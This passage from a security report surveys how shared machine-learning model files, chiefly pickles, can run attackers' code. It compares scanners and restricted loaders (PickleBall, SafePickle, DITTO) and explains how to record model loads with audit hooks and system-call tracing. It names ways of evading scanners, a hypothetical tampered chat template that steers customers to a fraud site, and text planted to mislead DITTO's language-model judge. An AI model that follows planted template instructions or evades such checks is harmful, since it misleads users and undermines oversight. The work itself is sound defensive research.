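Google's security team, which handled the reports about Keras, at first decided that the HDF5 flaw did not need fixing. It told the researchers that it no longer considered safe mode a security boundary, and that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". The Keras team nevertheless extended safe mode to HDF5 files in version 3.11.3. Google's view is more realistic about what a Python library can guarantee, since the first fix to Keras soon needed another. But the option is called safe mode, and Keras's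 documentation warns about code execution only when it is off, so users could hardly be expected to know that Google did not rely on it.

Fixes also take time to reach users. Digregorio and colleagues counted downloads of Keras in the three weeks after version 3.9 came out in March 2025. Version 3.9 had the most downloads, but the next two were versions from 2023, with 1.1 million and 900,000. As with models, the number of downloads isn't the number of users, but automated systems set to install a particular old version are just as exposed as people who install it.

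### What users believe about the safe options

The same researchers surveyed 62 people, recruited through social media and direct contact, and analysed the answers of the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Of these, 33 worked mainly in machine learning or AI and nine in cybersecurity. They did not tell participants that the survey was about security. They showed them short pieces of code that loaded a model someone else had shared, and asked them to rate from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would feel running each piece.

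| Code shown | Average comfort | Worried about code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights-only off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights-only on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Survey participants were right to feel safer with the options on, because each blocks some attacks, but their worry fell too far. Only eight still worried about code execution with Keras's safe mode on, and four of those were cybersecurity specialists. The name "safe mode" may have contributed, since PyTorch's `weights_only`, which describes what the option loads, reassured people less. However, participants also learned that the PyTorch option required them to get the model's code separately, which may have given them a good reason to worry. The survey can't separate the two explanations.

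Another 39 of the 53 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with security scanners, such as Hugging Face. The sample is too small for these percentages to describe machine-learning engineers in general. The survey also measured what people said about a piece of code, which may differ from what they do at work.

### What each format stores

Digregorio and colleagues also compared the formats of the frameworks Keras, TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost. They asked whether a file could restore a complete model by itself, and whether it stored Python code or only a description. The table adds safetensors and GGUF, which they left for future work.

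| Format | What it stores | Can it run an attacker's code? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, joblib | Any Python object, including a whole model | Yes, by design |
| Pickle, opened with PyTorch's weights-only option | Weights | The loader is meant to prevent it |
| `.keras` | Architecture, weights, training settings | Yes with safe mode off; otherwise only through a flaw |
| HDF5 (older Keras models) | Architecture, weights, training settings | Yes with safe mode off; before Keras 3.11.3, also with it on |
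| SavedModel (TensorFlow) | A graph of operations, and weights | Yes, by design |
| Skops | A description of a scikit-learn model | Only if the user approves a harmful type, or through a flaw |
| ONNX | A graph limited to predefined operations, and weights | Unlikely, though outside libraries can add operations |
| XGBoost's JSON format | A model of one fixed kind | It stores no code |
| Safetensors | Weights and their layout | No |
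| GGUF | Weights, settings, chat template | The template runs later, with each conversation |

The safer formats are safer because they store less or allow fewer kinds of model. ONNX can hold a complete model without Python code because it describes every model with a limited set of mathematical operations. Many scikit-learn models use something outside that set, so engineers can't convert them. ONNX also suits running a finished model better than training it further. XGBoost's format is simple because the library makes only one kind of model and already contains the code for it. But XGBoost's documentation recommends pickle to people who also need to save the training settings, so they lose the safer format's protection.

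A model in TensorFlow's SavedModel format can carry an attack that needs no Python code and runs after the model has loaded. The format stores a graph of TensorFlow operations, and earlier research that Digregorio and colleagues cite found that attackers could misuse TensorFlow's legitimate functions to read files and send messages over the network while the model was in use. A company that monitored only the loading of the model would miss such an attack.

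Of the five model hubs the researchers compared, only Hugging Face documented any scanning of uploaded models. PyTorch Hub, which lets users load a model from any public GitHub repository with a single command, downloaded the repository and ran its loading code without scanning it.

With Hugging Face's permission, the researchers uploaded test files for all six flaws several weeks after the flaws became public. The site labelled three of them unsafe. One never received a final label because a scan stayed stuck in the queue. The site labelled the other two, both Skops files, "Safe", although none of its scanners supported the format. The label meant only that no scanner had found anything, but the 39 people who said hubs made them more comfortable might have taken it to mean that the files had been checked.

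### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

A safetensors file has no equivalent of `GLOBAL` or `REDUCE`, so a program can read the whole file without importing or calling anything the file names. For the help-desk company, this removes the attack that needs the least from the user, in which opening the weight file is enough to run the attacker's code. The company still has to make sure its software does not fall back to pickle when a repository has no safetensors files.

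The weights still need Python code to build the layers that use them. Digregorio and colleagues point out that every weights-only format therefore requires users to trust whoever supplies that code. If the engineers download a safetensors model but copy its architecture code from a stranger's GitHub page, they still risk running an attacker's code, now from the architecture file instead of the weights file.

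The Diffusers flaws show that storing weights in a safe format does not always prevent a model from running an attacker's code. A repository could have stored all its weights in safetensors and still run code through a `None.py`, because Diffusers imported that file to build the pipeline. A user who had checked only the weight format could still have lost control of the computer.

The help-desk service is safer than that user because it loads safetensors files into a standard architecture and leaves `trust_remote_code` off. An attacker would need a flaw in the libraries or a compromised copy of them to run code on its server. Neither precaution restricts what the weights make the model say or what the chat template adds to each conversation.

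## What can scanners and restricted loaders catch?

The help-desk company avoids pickle by choosing a model with safetensors weights, but not every publisher offers them. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a March 2025 survey of 16,661 Hugging Face repositories, each with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Of these repositories, 44.9% contained pickle files. Many of those also offered safetensors, but 4,553 had only pickle, and people downloaded pickle-only models more than 400 million times a month.

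In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, again with more than 1,000 monthly downloads. The earlier survey's 44.9% covered repositories of every age, so the difference doesn't measure a fall in pickle's overall share, but it suggests that publishers of new, popular models choose pickle far less often. Older models are still in use, and an engineer who needs one has to decide whether it is safe to open.

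### Lists of functions and their errors

Scanners and restricted loaders can help with this decision. Most of them assess a pickle by the names of the functions it would import when loaded.

| Design | Example | How it works | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden list | ModelScan | Flags functions known to be dangerous | Misses harmful functions that nobody has listed |
| Permitted list | Fickling | Flags every function that is not on the list | Flags harmless models |
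| Trained classifier | SafePickle | Compares a file's features with those of labelled examples | Makes both errors on files unlike its examples |
| Loader with a policy | PyTorch's weights-only loader, PickleBall | Blocks functions outside the policy while Python reads the file | Refuses harmless models |

Lists of forbidden functions are hard to complete because many ordinary Python functions can run a command or write a file as part of some other job. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) searched Python's own libraries and three common packages and found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse. They tested four scanners (two open-source tools and two services that Hugging Face uses). The best one, from Protect AI, missed 89% of the functions, and the others missed nearly all of them. Protect AI updated its scanner after the researchers reported their findings,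 but even a longer list will miss functions discovered later.

A permitted list catches such functions because it flags any function not on it. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) ran several tools on 57 files that used functions from Liu and colleagues' research. ModelScan caught none, PickleScan caught seven and Fickling caught all 57. But Fickling also flagged 2,834 (94%) of 3,000 popular models that the researchers considered harmless, so its warnings are of little use to an engineer.

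PickleScan combines both kinds of list and leaves the user to judge any function that is on neither. Liu and colleagues argue that users will stop reading the scanner's warnings after seeing many harmless ones, and that some dangerous functions have innocent-looking names. Kellas and colleagues describe a popular model that finds names in English text using the language library flair. Hugging Face's scanner marked some of the model's imports as suspicious. To confirm that it was harmless, the researchers had to review its operations by hand and then read flair's source code, which few users would do for every download.

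### PyTorch's weights-only loader

As PyTorch's weights-only loader reads a file, it checks the functions the file refers to against a list of permitted ones. If a function isn't on the list, the loader stops with an error before the function can run. PyTorch has used this loader by default since version 2.6.

The list covers what PyTorch needs to rebuild weights, so models that store other kinds of object often fail to load. Kellas and colleagues could analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories in their survey. Of these, 219 (15.4%) contained at least one model that the loader would reject. These 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in the last month of the survey. Between them, the rejected models needed 36 functions outside the list, many of them from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers.

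PyTorch lets users add functions to the list, but they have to work out which ones are safe. Some libraries, such as flair and NeMo (NVIDIA's toolkit for building AI models), switch the protection off instead so that their models will load. The weights-only loader therefore doesn't protect an engineer who opens a flair model with flair's own loading function, even in the newest version of PyTorch.

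### PickleBall: a separate policy for each library

PickleBall replaces PyTorch's single allowlist with a policy for each library, because a harmless pickle should need only the functions that rebuild one kind of model. The program that trained and saved the model is usually unpublished, but the library that defines the model's class is public, and its code shows most of what a saved model can contain.

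To create a policy, the user gives PickleBall the library's source code and the name of the model's class. PickleBall analyses the code without running it and writes two lists, one of the functions and classes that a file may import and a shorter one of those it may call. It starts with the model's class and works through a queue:

1. If a class defines its own method for rebuilding saved objects, PickleBall adds the function that this method names to both lists. The types of the function's arguments join the queue.
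2. If a class has no such method, PickleBall adds the class to the import list only. Its subclasses and the types of its attributes join the queue.
3. Each class can enter the queue only once, and the policy is complete when the queue is empty.

Suppose a model class has one attribute, a tensor (a block of numbers), and a function rebuilds the tensor by reading numbers from a file. PickleBall puts the model class on the import list and the tensor class in the queue. It then finds the function that rebuilds the tensor and adds it to both lists. A function that starts a command shell isn't used to rebuild either object, so it appears on neither list.

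The separate list of calls matters because the import lists are long. Flair's policy allows 1,186 imports but only 62 calls, and an attacker usually needs a call to do harm.

PickleBall then replaces Python's pickle module and enforces the policy while a file loads. Its analysis can miss something a harmless model contains, since Python lets a program add new attributes to an object after creating it. When a file imports an object outside the policy, PickleBall therefore inserts an empty stand-in and raises an error only if something tries to use it. Twelve flair models contained leftover training information that the policy did not cover, and they still worked.

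Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Earlier researchers had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and Kellas and colleagues built the other two to get past scanners. PickleBall's policies for all 16 libraries blocked all 84. A harmless model counted as loaded only if it gave the same result in a test task as it did without PickleBall. By this measure, PickleBall loaded 201 of the 252 harmless models (79.8%), and the weights-only loader loaded 157 (62.3%).

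Of PickleBall's 51 failures, 44 were YOLO models, which recognise objects in images. Most of these files use inconsistent names for the library's functions, so the names do not match the policy. PickleBall loaded 182 of the 189 models from the other 14 libraries, or 96%. Whether it is practical therefore depends on the models a team uses. It loaded all 76 models from the sentence-transformers library but failed to load 36 of the 51 for YOLOv11.

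Generating a policy took a median of 14 seconds, and users need to repeat this only when the library changes. Enforcing it made loading 2.62% slower on average. However, the researchers compared PickleBall with a version of pickle written in Python, not the faster one written in C, so the percentage slowdown in ordinary use would probably be larger.

Kellas and colleagues also had to prepare some libraries by hand, because their analysis tool could not read newer Python features. PickleBall limits which functions a file can call, but it does not prevent an attacker from combining permitted functions in a harmful way. They knew of no such attack but left the question open. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) point out in *SafePickle* that PickleBall also assumes nobody has tampered with the library. If an attacker has altered the library's code, PickleBall will treat the attacker's functions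 as a normal part of loading.

### Tools that look beyond function names

The same function can appear in harmless and malicious files. Python's `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object, helps to rebuild some YOLO models, so a list that forbids it flags those models, but permitting it gives attackers another tool. SafePickle, from February 2026, and DITTO, from October 2026, use other information to tell harmless files from malicious ones.

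SafePickle calculates what share of a file's instructions belongs to each type, ignoring function names. A trained classifier then decides whether this mix looks more like the harmless or the malicious examples. Ohayon and colleagues collected 727 files from Hugging Face, converted them to readable Python and labelled them by hand, 648 as harmless and 79 as malicious. Their best classifier caught 87.5% of the malicious files in its test and passed 96.9% of the harmless ones. On the same collection, ModelScan and PickleScan caught nearly all the malicious files but also flagged every harmless one. Fickling caught 57% of the malicious files, and ClamAV, an ordinary antivirus program, caught 4%.

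The researchers summarise these results with the F1 score, which combines the share of malicious files caught with the share of warnings that were correct. They report 90.01% for SafePickle and 62.75% for the best existing scanner, but the two figures are not comparable. The scanners' scores cover malicious files only. SafePickle's published rates are consistent with a test set of 16 malicious and 130 harmless files, and they produce 90.01% only if the F1 scores for malicious and harmless files are averaged. For malicious files alone, SafePickle's score would be about 82%, which is still the highest. With only 16 malicious files, one more miss would lower its detection rate by about six percentage points.

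SafePickle did worse on unfamiliar files. When the researchers trained it on their own collection and tested it on PickleBall's, it caught 93% of the malicious files but passed only 60.8% of the harmless ones. PickleBall caught all the malicious files and passed 79.8% of the harmless ones. The paper reports F1 scores of 81.22% for SafePickle, 76.09% for PickleBall and 86.79% for PickleScan. SafePickle's score cannot be higher than PickleBall's if both come from the same files and formula, because SafePickle made more errors of both kinds.

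SafePickle's advantage is speed, at less than a millisecond per file. The researchers left for future work the question of how well it resists an attacker who deliberately changes the mix of instructions.

DITTO examines what a file does with each function. It simulates the pickle machine, following the file's instructions without executing the dangerous ones, and records what the file would have imported, called or changed. It then removes the routine steps and passes the rest to a language model to assess whether the file only rebuilds a model. In the record for one YOLO model, `getattr` fetched part of the object detector, and no later step accessed a file or the network. DITTO classified the model as harmless, whereas ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling had all flagged it.

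Qin and colleagues tested the four tools on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files.

| Tool | Files it could scan (of 1,051) | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% |

The percentages exclude files a tool could not scan. At these rates, a company that checked 200 harmless pickle models a year would get about 57 false alarms from PickleScan and one or two from DITTO.

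However, the choice of files gave DITTO an advantage. Of the 1,051 files, 715 came from the team's own study of other scanners' weaknesses, including 21 harmless models that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe. The results also depend on the language model, which in the main test was a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash. DITTO made no errors with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but with GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, all of them demonstrations that did something harmless, such as printing a message.

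DITTO took 4.2 seconds per file, while the other tools took about 0.2 seconds. An attacker could also put text in a file to mislead DITTO's language model. DITTO still recognised the attack when the researchers tried this, but they describe the test as preliminary. DITTO shows the recorded steps with its verdict, so an engineer can check a doubtful result. This would have helped with seven of its 20 false alarms over three runs, because in those seven the language model's verdict contradicted its own explanation.

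### Blind spots that a better list does not fix

Scanners can also miss an attack because they never examine the harmful instructions, as happened with the nullifAI models, which ReversingLabs reported in February 2025. The models' pickle data was corrupted, but the harmful instructions came early enough to run before Python reached the damage. Scanners designed for intact files did not flag the models.

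Scanners seem to have improved since then. Ohayon and colleagues tested PickleScan and ModelScan on five malicious files, four of them from the nullifAI case, and each scanner caught four. Both probably missed the file that wasn't from that case, which the researchers had chosen because Hugging Face's scanners had overlooked it.

Liu and colleagues found nine more ways a malformed file could make a scanner stop with an error, and seven of them got past all four scanners. An organisation can protect itself by treating a failed scan as a warning, but this would be inconvenient with ModelScan, which failed on about a fifth of the files in Qin and colleagues' test.

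Scanners can also miss a pickle packed in a format they do not support. Frameworks accept pickles inside several kinds of archive and compressed file. Liu and colleagues identified 22 routes by which five frameworks can load a pickle. They put an easily recognised command in each test file, but all four scanners missed it on 19 of the routes.

Keras's developers responded by closing one route in version 3.9.0, but the TorchServe team considered its route an intended feature. NVIDIA closed one of NeMo's routes but postponed work on another, which it was "unable to remediate" without "rendering the application unusable". Scanners therefore have to handle the remaining routes. DITTO lets the framework's own loader find the pickle, then intercepts the pickle before it runs. It could scan all seven sample files that Qin and colleagues took from this research, while ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling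 could scan none.

A pickle names functions but doesn't contain their code, and the *ShadowPickle* attacks exploit this. A loader that approves a name relies on the code behind it being the usual code. Pradhan and colleagues created three groups of 1,000 malicious models. The models in one group used a permitted name, but a malicious package already installed on the computer had replaced the code behind it. PyTorch's weights-only loader missed 961 of these 1,000 models. It blocked all 2,000 models in the other groups, which used functions outside its list of permitted functions. PickleScan and ModelScan missed all 3,000.

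The attack on the weights-only loader works only if the victim has installed the attacker's package. Code in an installed package can run whenever a program imports it, so such an attacker may not need a malicious model. Still, 31 of the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories on Hugging Face included a list of packages for users to install. Before the model loads, the researchers' fix checks whether anyone has altered the Python installation. They report that it improved the weights-only loader's F1 score by 19% and Fickling's by 5%.

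### Why the results do not give a ranking

Four of these papers tested ModelScan on both harmless and malicious files, and their results differ widely.

| Test | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|
| Kellas and colleagues | 16 of 252 | 9 of 84 |
| Ohayon and colleagues, on nearly the same files | All | None |
| Qin and colleagues | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| Pradhan and colleagues | 0 of 3,000 | 3,000 of 3,000 |

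Part of the difference may come from how the researchers counted. Ohayon and colleagues treated any issue that ModelScan reported as a verdict of "malicious", which may explain why it flagged every harmless file in their test. The choice of files also matters. The harmless models in Pradhan and colleagues' test had all already passed Hugging Face's scanners. ModelScan and PickleScan are open versions of two of those scanners, so their lack of false alarms is unsurprising. The 3,000 malicious models in the same test were variations on three attacks, so they provide little evidence of how ModelScan handles other attacks.

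Earlier scanners had detected most of the malicious files in PickleBall's collection, so these files are probably easier to catch than those still undiscovered. Qin and colleagues examined one of the 84 files labeled malicious and found it harmless, so PickleBall's perfect result includes a file that didn't need to be blocked.

PickleBall's 84 out of 84 and DITTO's 92 out of 92 also come from test sets too small to show which tool misses fewer attacks. Even if the 84 files were a random sample of all malicious pickles, a tool that missed 3.5% of such files would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching all 84.

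An engineer choosing between tools would learn more by running them on the same files, preferably models the company already uses. This would show how many false alarms each tool raises in practice. To compare how many attacks the tools miss, the engineer would also need malicious files from outside each one's own test set.

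## What should a record of a model load contain?

A scanner can apply only the rules it has on the day of the scan. Suppose the help-desk company scans a new model in March, finds nothing and loads it on six servers. In June a security company reports that the model is malicious and publishes the digests of its files. The help-desk company needs to know which servers loaded those exact files, what the files did there, and which passwords they could have read. By June the engineers may have updated the model and replaced the servers, so the answers depend on what they recorded in March.

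### Five places to observe a load

Code in a model can interfere most easily with records made inside the program that loads the model. Records made further outside that program are safer but contain less detail about what it was doing.

| Place | What it can record | What it leaves out | Cost | Can code in the loading process silence it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application log | The model and settings the engineers chose | Anything they did not think to log | Almost none | Yes, easily |
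| Python audit hooks | Imports, pickle lookups, files, processes and connections | Actions by compiled code and by other programs | Depends on what the hook does | Yes, though some hooks are harder to silence |
| Operating-system calls | Files, processes and connections of any program | The Python code responsible | Slight, or seconds per load, depending on the tool | Not normally, without administrator rights |
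| Container platform | Which software started, where and when, and how it ended | What happened in between | Little, since the platform keeps such records anyway | Not without access to the platform |
| Network gateway | Destinations, times and amounts of data | The contents of encrypted traffic, and anything that stays on the machine | Another system to run | No, but it can use an ordinary-looking destination |

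The application log is the best record of what the engineers meant to load, because their code contains the repository name and settings. But if a pickle's code runs during `from_pretrained`, it can change the program's logging functions or end the program before it reaches a log message placed after the call. A message placed before the call is safer, but it can't show what the pickle's code did.

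### Python audit hooks

*PEP 578* (Dower, 2018), a design document for the Python language, proposed audit hooks because existing monitoring tools gave too little context. An operating-system monitor might report that something had started listening for connections on port 5678, but not which process it was or what the program was doing at the time. Other tools could miss an action entirely, as when a company that monitored the download program curl failed to notice a download made with Python's own function.

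Python has had audit hooks since version 3.8. An engineer registers a function, and Python calls it when certain sensitive actions take place, passing the name of the event and its details. The function can log the event, stop the action with an error or end the program. Python's *Audit events table* lists well over a hundred events, of which these matter most when a model loads:

| Event | Details | What it can reveal |
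|---|---|---|
| `import` | Module name and search paths | A module that the model should not need |
| `pickle.find_class` | Module and name | Which function or class a pickle looks up |
| `open` | Path and mode | A password file being read, or a model file being changed |
| `subprocess.Popen`, `os.system` | The command | A command shell or a download program |
| `socket.getaddrinfo`, `socket.connect` | Host name or address | Contact with an unfamiliar server |
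| `ctypes.dlopen` | Library name | Compiled code joining the program |
| `compile`, `exec` | Source text or code object | Python code created while the program runs |

The pickle described earlier, which prints "hello", would cause a `pickle.find_class` event with the details `builtins` and `print`. The printing itself would cause no event, because Python does not report ordinary function calls. If the file instead named the function that runs operating-system commands, an `os.system` event containing the command would follow the lookup event. A hook that stopped the load at the lookup would prevent the command from running.

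The help-desk service loads safetensors files, so a `pickle.find_class` event would show its engineers that some part of the software had opened a pickle. The absence of the event would be weaker evidence that no pickle was opened, because some libraries read pickles with their own code, as PyTorch's weights-only loader does.

Hooks also miss compiled code, written in a language such as C or Rust, that contacts the operating system directly. The safetensors library opens weight files from Rust, so the four largest files in the help-desk service may never appear as Python `open` events. Heimes (2019), the developer who had the final say on the proposal, conceded in *PEP 578*, a mailing-list reply, that Python could not provide a fully secure hook for such code. When Python starts another program, the hook receives the command but no information about what that program does next.

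Dower's proposal included a second hook, which lets a company check each file of Python code before Python runs it, for example by comparing the file's digest with an approved one. This check covers a model's custom code but not pickles, which Dower excluded because programs do not normally open them in order to run code. He proposed separate audit events for pickles instead.

In Dower's tests, most benchmarks ran between 5% faster and 5% slower than before when no hook was attached. He did not measure the slowdown from an attached hook, reasoning that anyone who adds one has chosen to accept it. A service loads its model only when it starts, so a small delay then hardly matters. However, Python has no function for removing a hook, so it stays active while the service answers customers.

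Even without such a function, malicious code runs in the same process as the hook and may be able to change the memory that holds it. Python's *Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes*, a change to the official documentation, warns that malicious code "can trivially disable or bypass" hooks added from Python. It tells developers to add security hooks through Python's C interface before Python starts, and to deal with modules such as `ctypes` that allow arbitrary changes to memory. Administrators can add hooks this early by distributing a version of Python in which auditing is always on. They can't simply remove `ctypes` from a model server, because PyTorch uses it. Dower and Heimes (2019), in *Auditing Hooks and Security Transparency for Python*, described the hooks as "one piece of a complete security solution".

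Dower thought detecting an intrusion mattered more than preventing it early, because an attacker whose first method fails will generally try one that is harder to notice. This makes sense when someone is watching the records. But if the help-desk server restarts at three in the morning, the records may go unread for hours, so it would be safer to stop the load when it attempts something the service should never do, such as starting a command shell.

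### System calls

A program in any language has to call the operating system to open a file, start a process or make a connection, so a record of these calls covers the compiled code that Python's hooks miss. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* notes that a monitor built into Keras would be open to the same manipulation that let a model file switch off safe mode, which is another reason to keep the record outside the machine-learning framework.

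Linux offers several ways to make such a record. The tool strace uses a debugging interface called ptrace, which pauses the program at each system call and hands control to strace. Linux audit logs the calls that match an administrator's rules. With eBPF, small programs run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, and report selected events. Linux audit and eBPF are better suited to a live service because they avoid ptrace's pauses.

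The paper's own tool, RE-MOAT, uses ptrace. On a laptop that ran the models without a graphics processor, setup took 0.1 to 2.3 seconds and tracing added 0.001 to 3.2 seconds. The added time grew with model size, because reading a larger file takes more system calls, but it became a smaller share of the total loading time. The researchers consider RE-MOAT suitable for scanning models and recommend a lighter method for monitoring live services.

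Engineers can't interpret system calls by name alone. The call `mmap` may reserve memory or give the program access to a file, and `clone` may start a thread or a separate process. RE-MOAT therefore translates each call and its details into an action, such as reading a particular file. To separate the load from the process's other activity, it sends the process one signal immediately before the loading function runs and another immediately after.

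RE-MOAT also imports the framework before the first signal, which keeps a lot of routine activity out of the record. This is reasonable for the researchers, who assume the framework is trustworthy. The help-desk company can't assume that every package it installs is trustworthy, so its record should start before its program imports anything.

The two kinds of record work well together. In an earlier study that the paper describes, Casey and colleagues traced both Python activity and system calls while models loaded. From system calls alone, an engineer might see that the help-desk server had started a shell. Adding a Python record could also show that, a moment earlier, a pickle had looked up the function that started the shell.

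### The container platform and the network gateway

A container is a package that holds a program and the libraries it needs, and runs the program separately from others on the same machine. The platform that manages a company's containers records which package it started, on which machine, at what time, and whether the program ended normally. This record shows that a model load should have taken place, even if the program itself logged nothing, but it doesn't identify the model's files if the service downloads them after the container starts.

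A network gateway is a machine or service that a company's traffic passes through on its way to the internet. Code on the model server cannot edit the gateway's records, but it can make them uninformative. In the ARTEX campaign, for example, a gateway would have recorded only another connection to Hugging Face. An upload from a server that normally only downloads might have looked odd, but passwords are so small that it would have been easy to overlook.

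### A sample record

The record below combines information from these layers for the help-desk service's first load of its model. All the values in it are fictional except the beginning of the first weight file's digest.

| Field | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 September 2026, 08:14:07 to 08:16:52 UTC | Did the load happen before or after a known change or attack? |
| Machine | `helpdesk-03`, with the digest of its container package | Which computers need examination? |
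| Account | `svc-helpdesk` | What could code in the model have read or changed? |
| Process | Number 4127, `python serve.py`, started by the container platform | Did the service load the model, or did someone load it by hand? |
| Repository | `example-lab/assistant-7b` | Where did the model come from? |
| Commit identifier | `9d1c…40e7`, stored in full | Which version did the engineers request? |
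| File digests | `model-00001-of-00004.safetensors`: `b6d4b6e8…`; `tokenizer_config.json`: `52f03a1c…`; nine more files | Which exact bytes were on the server? |
| Library versions | Python 3.13.5, PyTorch 2.8.0, Transformers 4.57.1, safetensors 0.6.2, and the other installed packages | Did the software have a flaw that became known later? |
| Loader settings | `trust_remote_code=False`, `use_safetensors=True`, revision pinned | Which protections were on? |
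| Actions observed | Read 11 model files; wrote only to the model folder; connected only to Hugging Face; no pickle lookups; no new processes | What did the load do to the computer? |
| Outcome | Completed | Did the load finish or stop partway? |

Some fields, such as the library version, become useful only months later. When Hugging Face closed the gap in `trust_remote_code` in June 2026, a company that had recorded the Transformers version at each load could have listed every service still using an earlier one. A record of the `trust_remote_code` setting alone would have been misleading, because the setting was off in the affected programs too.

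The service has to compute the digests from the files on its own disk, because digests copied from the hub's page would show what the hub offered rather than what arrived. It should compute them after the download and before the load, from files that no other program can change in the meantime. Otherwise the record could have the same fault as the Diffusers check, which examined one version of a file while the loader used another. The help-desk model's weights take up about 15 gigabytes, so computing the digests at 500 megabytes per second would take about half a minute.

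The company should keep some details out of the record. The `subprocess.Popen` event includes the new process's environment settings, where servers often keep passwords, so a hook that recorded every detail would copy those passwords to another system.

A summary like this is small enough to keep for years. If 50 servers each restarted once a day and every record took 10 kilobytes, the company would collect less than 200 megabytes a year. A full list of system calls takes much more space, so the company might keep it for only a few weeks.

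### Why a model's name cannot reveal a swap

Suppose an intruder gets into the help-desk server on Tuesday night and edits the chat template in the local model folder. The edit adds an instruction to send customers who ask about refunds to a fraudulent site. The service loads the altered file when it restarts on Thursday.

| Field | Monday's load | Thursday's load |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and version | `assistant-7b`, 1.0 | `assistant-7b`, 1.0 |
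| Commit identifier | `9d1c…40e7` | `9d1c…40e7` |
| Digest of the first weight file | `b6d4b6e8…` | `b6d4b6e8…` |
| Digest of `tokenizer_config.json` | `52f03a1c…` | `c81e77d0…` |

The name and version come from the service's settings, which the intruder did not change. The commit identifier shows which version the engineers requested from the hub, and it stays the same when someone edits their local copy. The digests of the weights also match, because the template is in another file. Only the digest of `tokenizer_config.json` reveals the change, so the record needs a digest for every file the service loads.

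### What the Coalition for Secure AI asks organisations to log

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) nevertheless relies on names and versions to detect swaps. The coalition includes AI and security specialists from companies such as Cisco, IBM and Microsoft. Its framework explains how to prepare for, investigate and recover from attacks on AI systems.

The framework lists twelve items to log while an AI system is in use:

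- the time, the identity of the user or machine, and an identifier for the session
- the text sent to the model and its answer
- the model's name and version
- the number of tokens and the response time
- the documents the system retrieved and the tools it called
- the model's confidence and any drift, meaning a change over time in its inputs or outputs

According to the framework, recording the model's name and version helps ensure that organisations use only approved models and helps detect "unauthorized model swapping". The framework also calls for records of "AI System Activity", which covers deployments, updates, shutdowns and failures. These records should help detect unauthorised deployments and "version tampering".

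Such records would reveal that an employee had replaced the approved model with a differently named one, which may well happen more often than an attack. They would also show that the help-desk service restarted on Thursday. But neither list includes file digests, commit identifiers, the names of the files loaded or the loader's settings, so the entries for Monday's and Thursday's models would be identical. The models' answers about refunds would differ, and under the framework organisations should log them, but someone would have to notice the fraudulent site among thousands of ordinary replies.

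The framework's cover has an example of a stricter identifier, a 40-character version string the same length as a commit identifier. The cover is dated 27 October 2025, but a line inside gives the approval date as 27 October 2026, apparently by mistake. A reader who needed to confirm which text they had could therefore rely more on the version string than on the date.

Other parts of the framework come closer to identifying a model's files. It calls for organisations to keep an inventory of their models and dependencies, and it recommends that investigators copy the model's weights before they start to contain an attack. Investigators could compute the compromised model's digests from that copy, but they would need earlier digests to work out when the files had changed.

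The gap probably exists because the framework was designed for other kinds of attack. None of its six sample response plans deals with a tampered model file, and most concern attacks through prompts, stored memories or retrieved documents. In its announcement, the Coalition for Secure AI (2025) lists prompt logs, model activity, tool use and changes to memory as the records to keep. The coalition covers model signing in a separate framework. A company that followed only the incident response framework would benefit from adding the commit identifier, the digests and the loader settings to its records.

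### Getting the record off the machine

The help-desk service needs write access to its own log, so malicious code running with the service's privileges can usually edit or delete that log. The service should therefore send its records to another machine that accepts new entries from the service but doesn't let it change old ones. The Coalition for Secure AI's framework recommends connecting AI systems to a SIEM, a central system that collects and compares security records from across an organisation.

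The program should send records promptly because the most useful one may be the last before an attack. If it saves everything for a single message after the load, code in a pickle can end the program before it sends anything. It is safer to send one message with the digests and settings before the load, have the hook send each event as it happens, and send another message with the outcome afterwards. Malicious code can't retract messages that have already arrived, though it may stop later ones.

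Malicious code that controls the process can also send false messages, such as a report of a normal load with no new processes or unusual connections. The receiving system should therefore itself record the time and sender of each message, and the system-call record should come from a separate program that the service's account cannot control. If the service reports no new processes but the system-call record shows that a shell started, the contradiction is a reason to investigate.

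### What a missing record can mean

A load that leaves no record may have an innocent explanation. The server may have run out of memory, which is common with large models, or the network may have failed. An engineer may have loaded the model on a laptop without logging. Heimes (2021) notes that audit hooks may also fail to run very late in Python's shutdown, so a few missing events at the end of a program are normal.

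In Dower's design, Python sends its hooks an event that nobody can cancel before it clears them. Python normally does this as it shuts down, so the same event in the middle of a load would suggest that someone was trying to turn the hooks off. An attacker who overwrote the hook in memory might not trigger the event, and the records would then stop with no warning.

The help-desk company can find such gaps by numbering its messages and comparing them with the container platform's list of starts. If the first message arrived but the second did not, the platform's record may show that the program ran out of memory. If the program is still answering customers, a crash can't explain the missing message. If the network was also working, the engineers should disconnect the server, keep a copy of its disk and memory for investigation, and replace every password the service could read.

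## Can harmful loading be told from normal loading?

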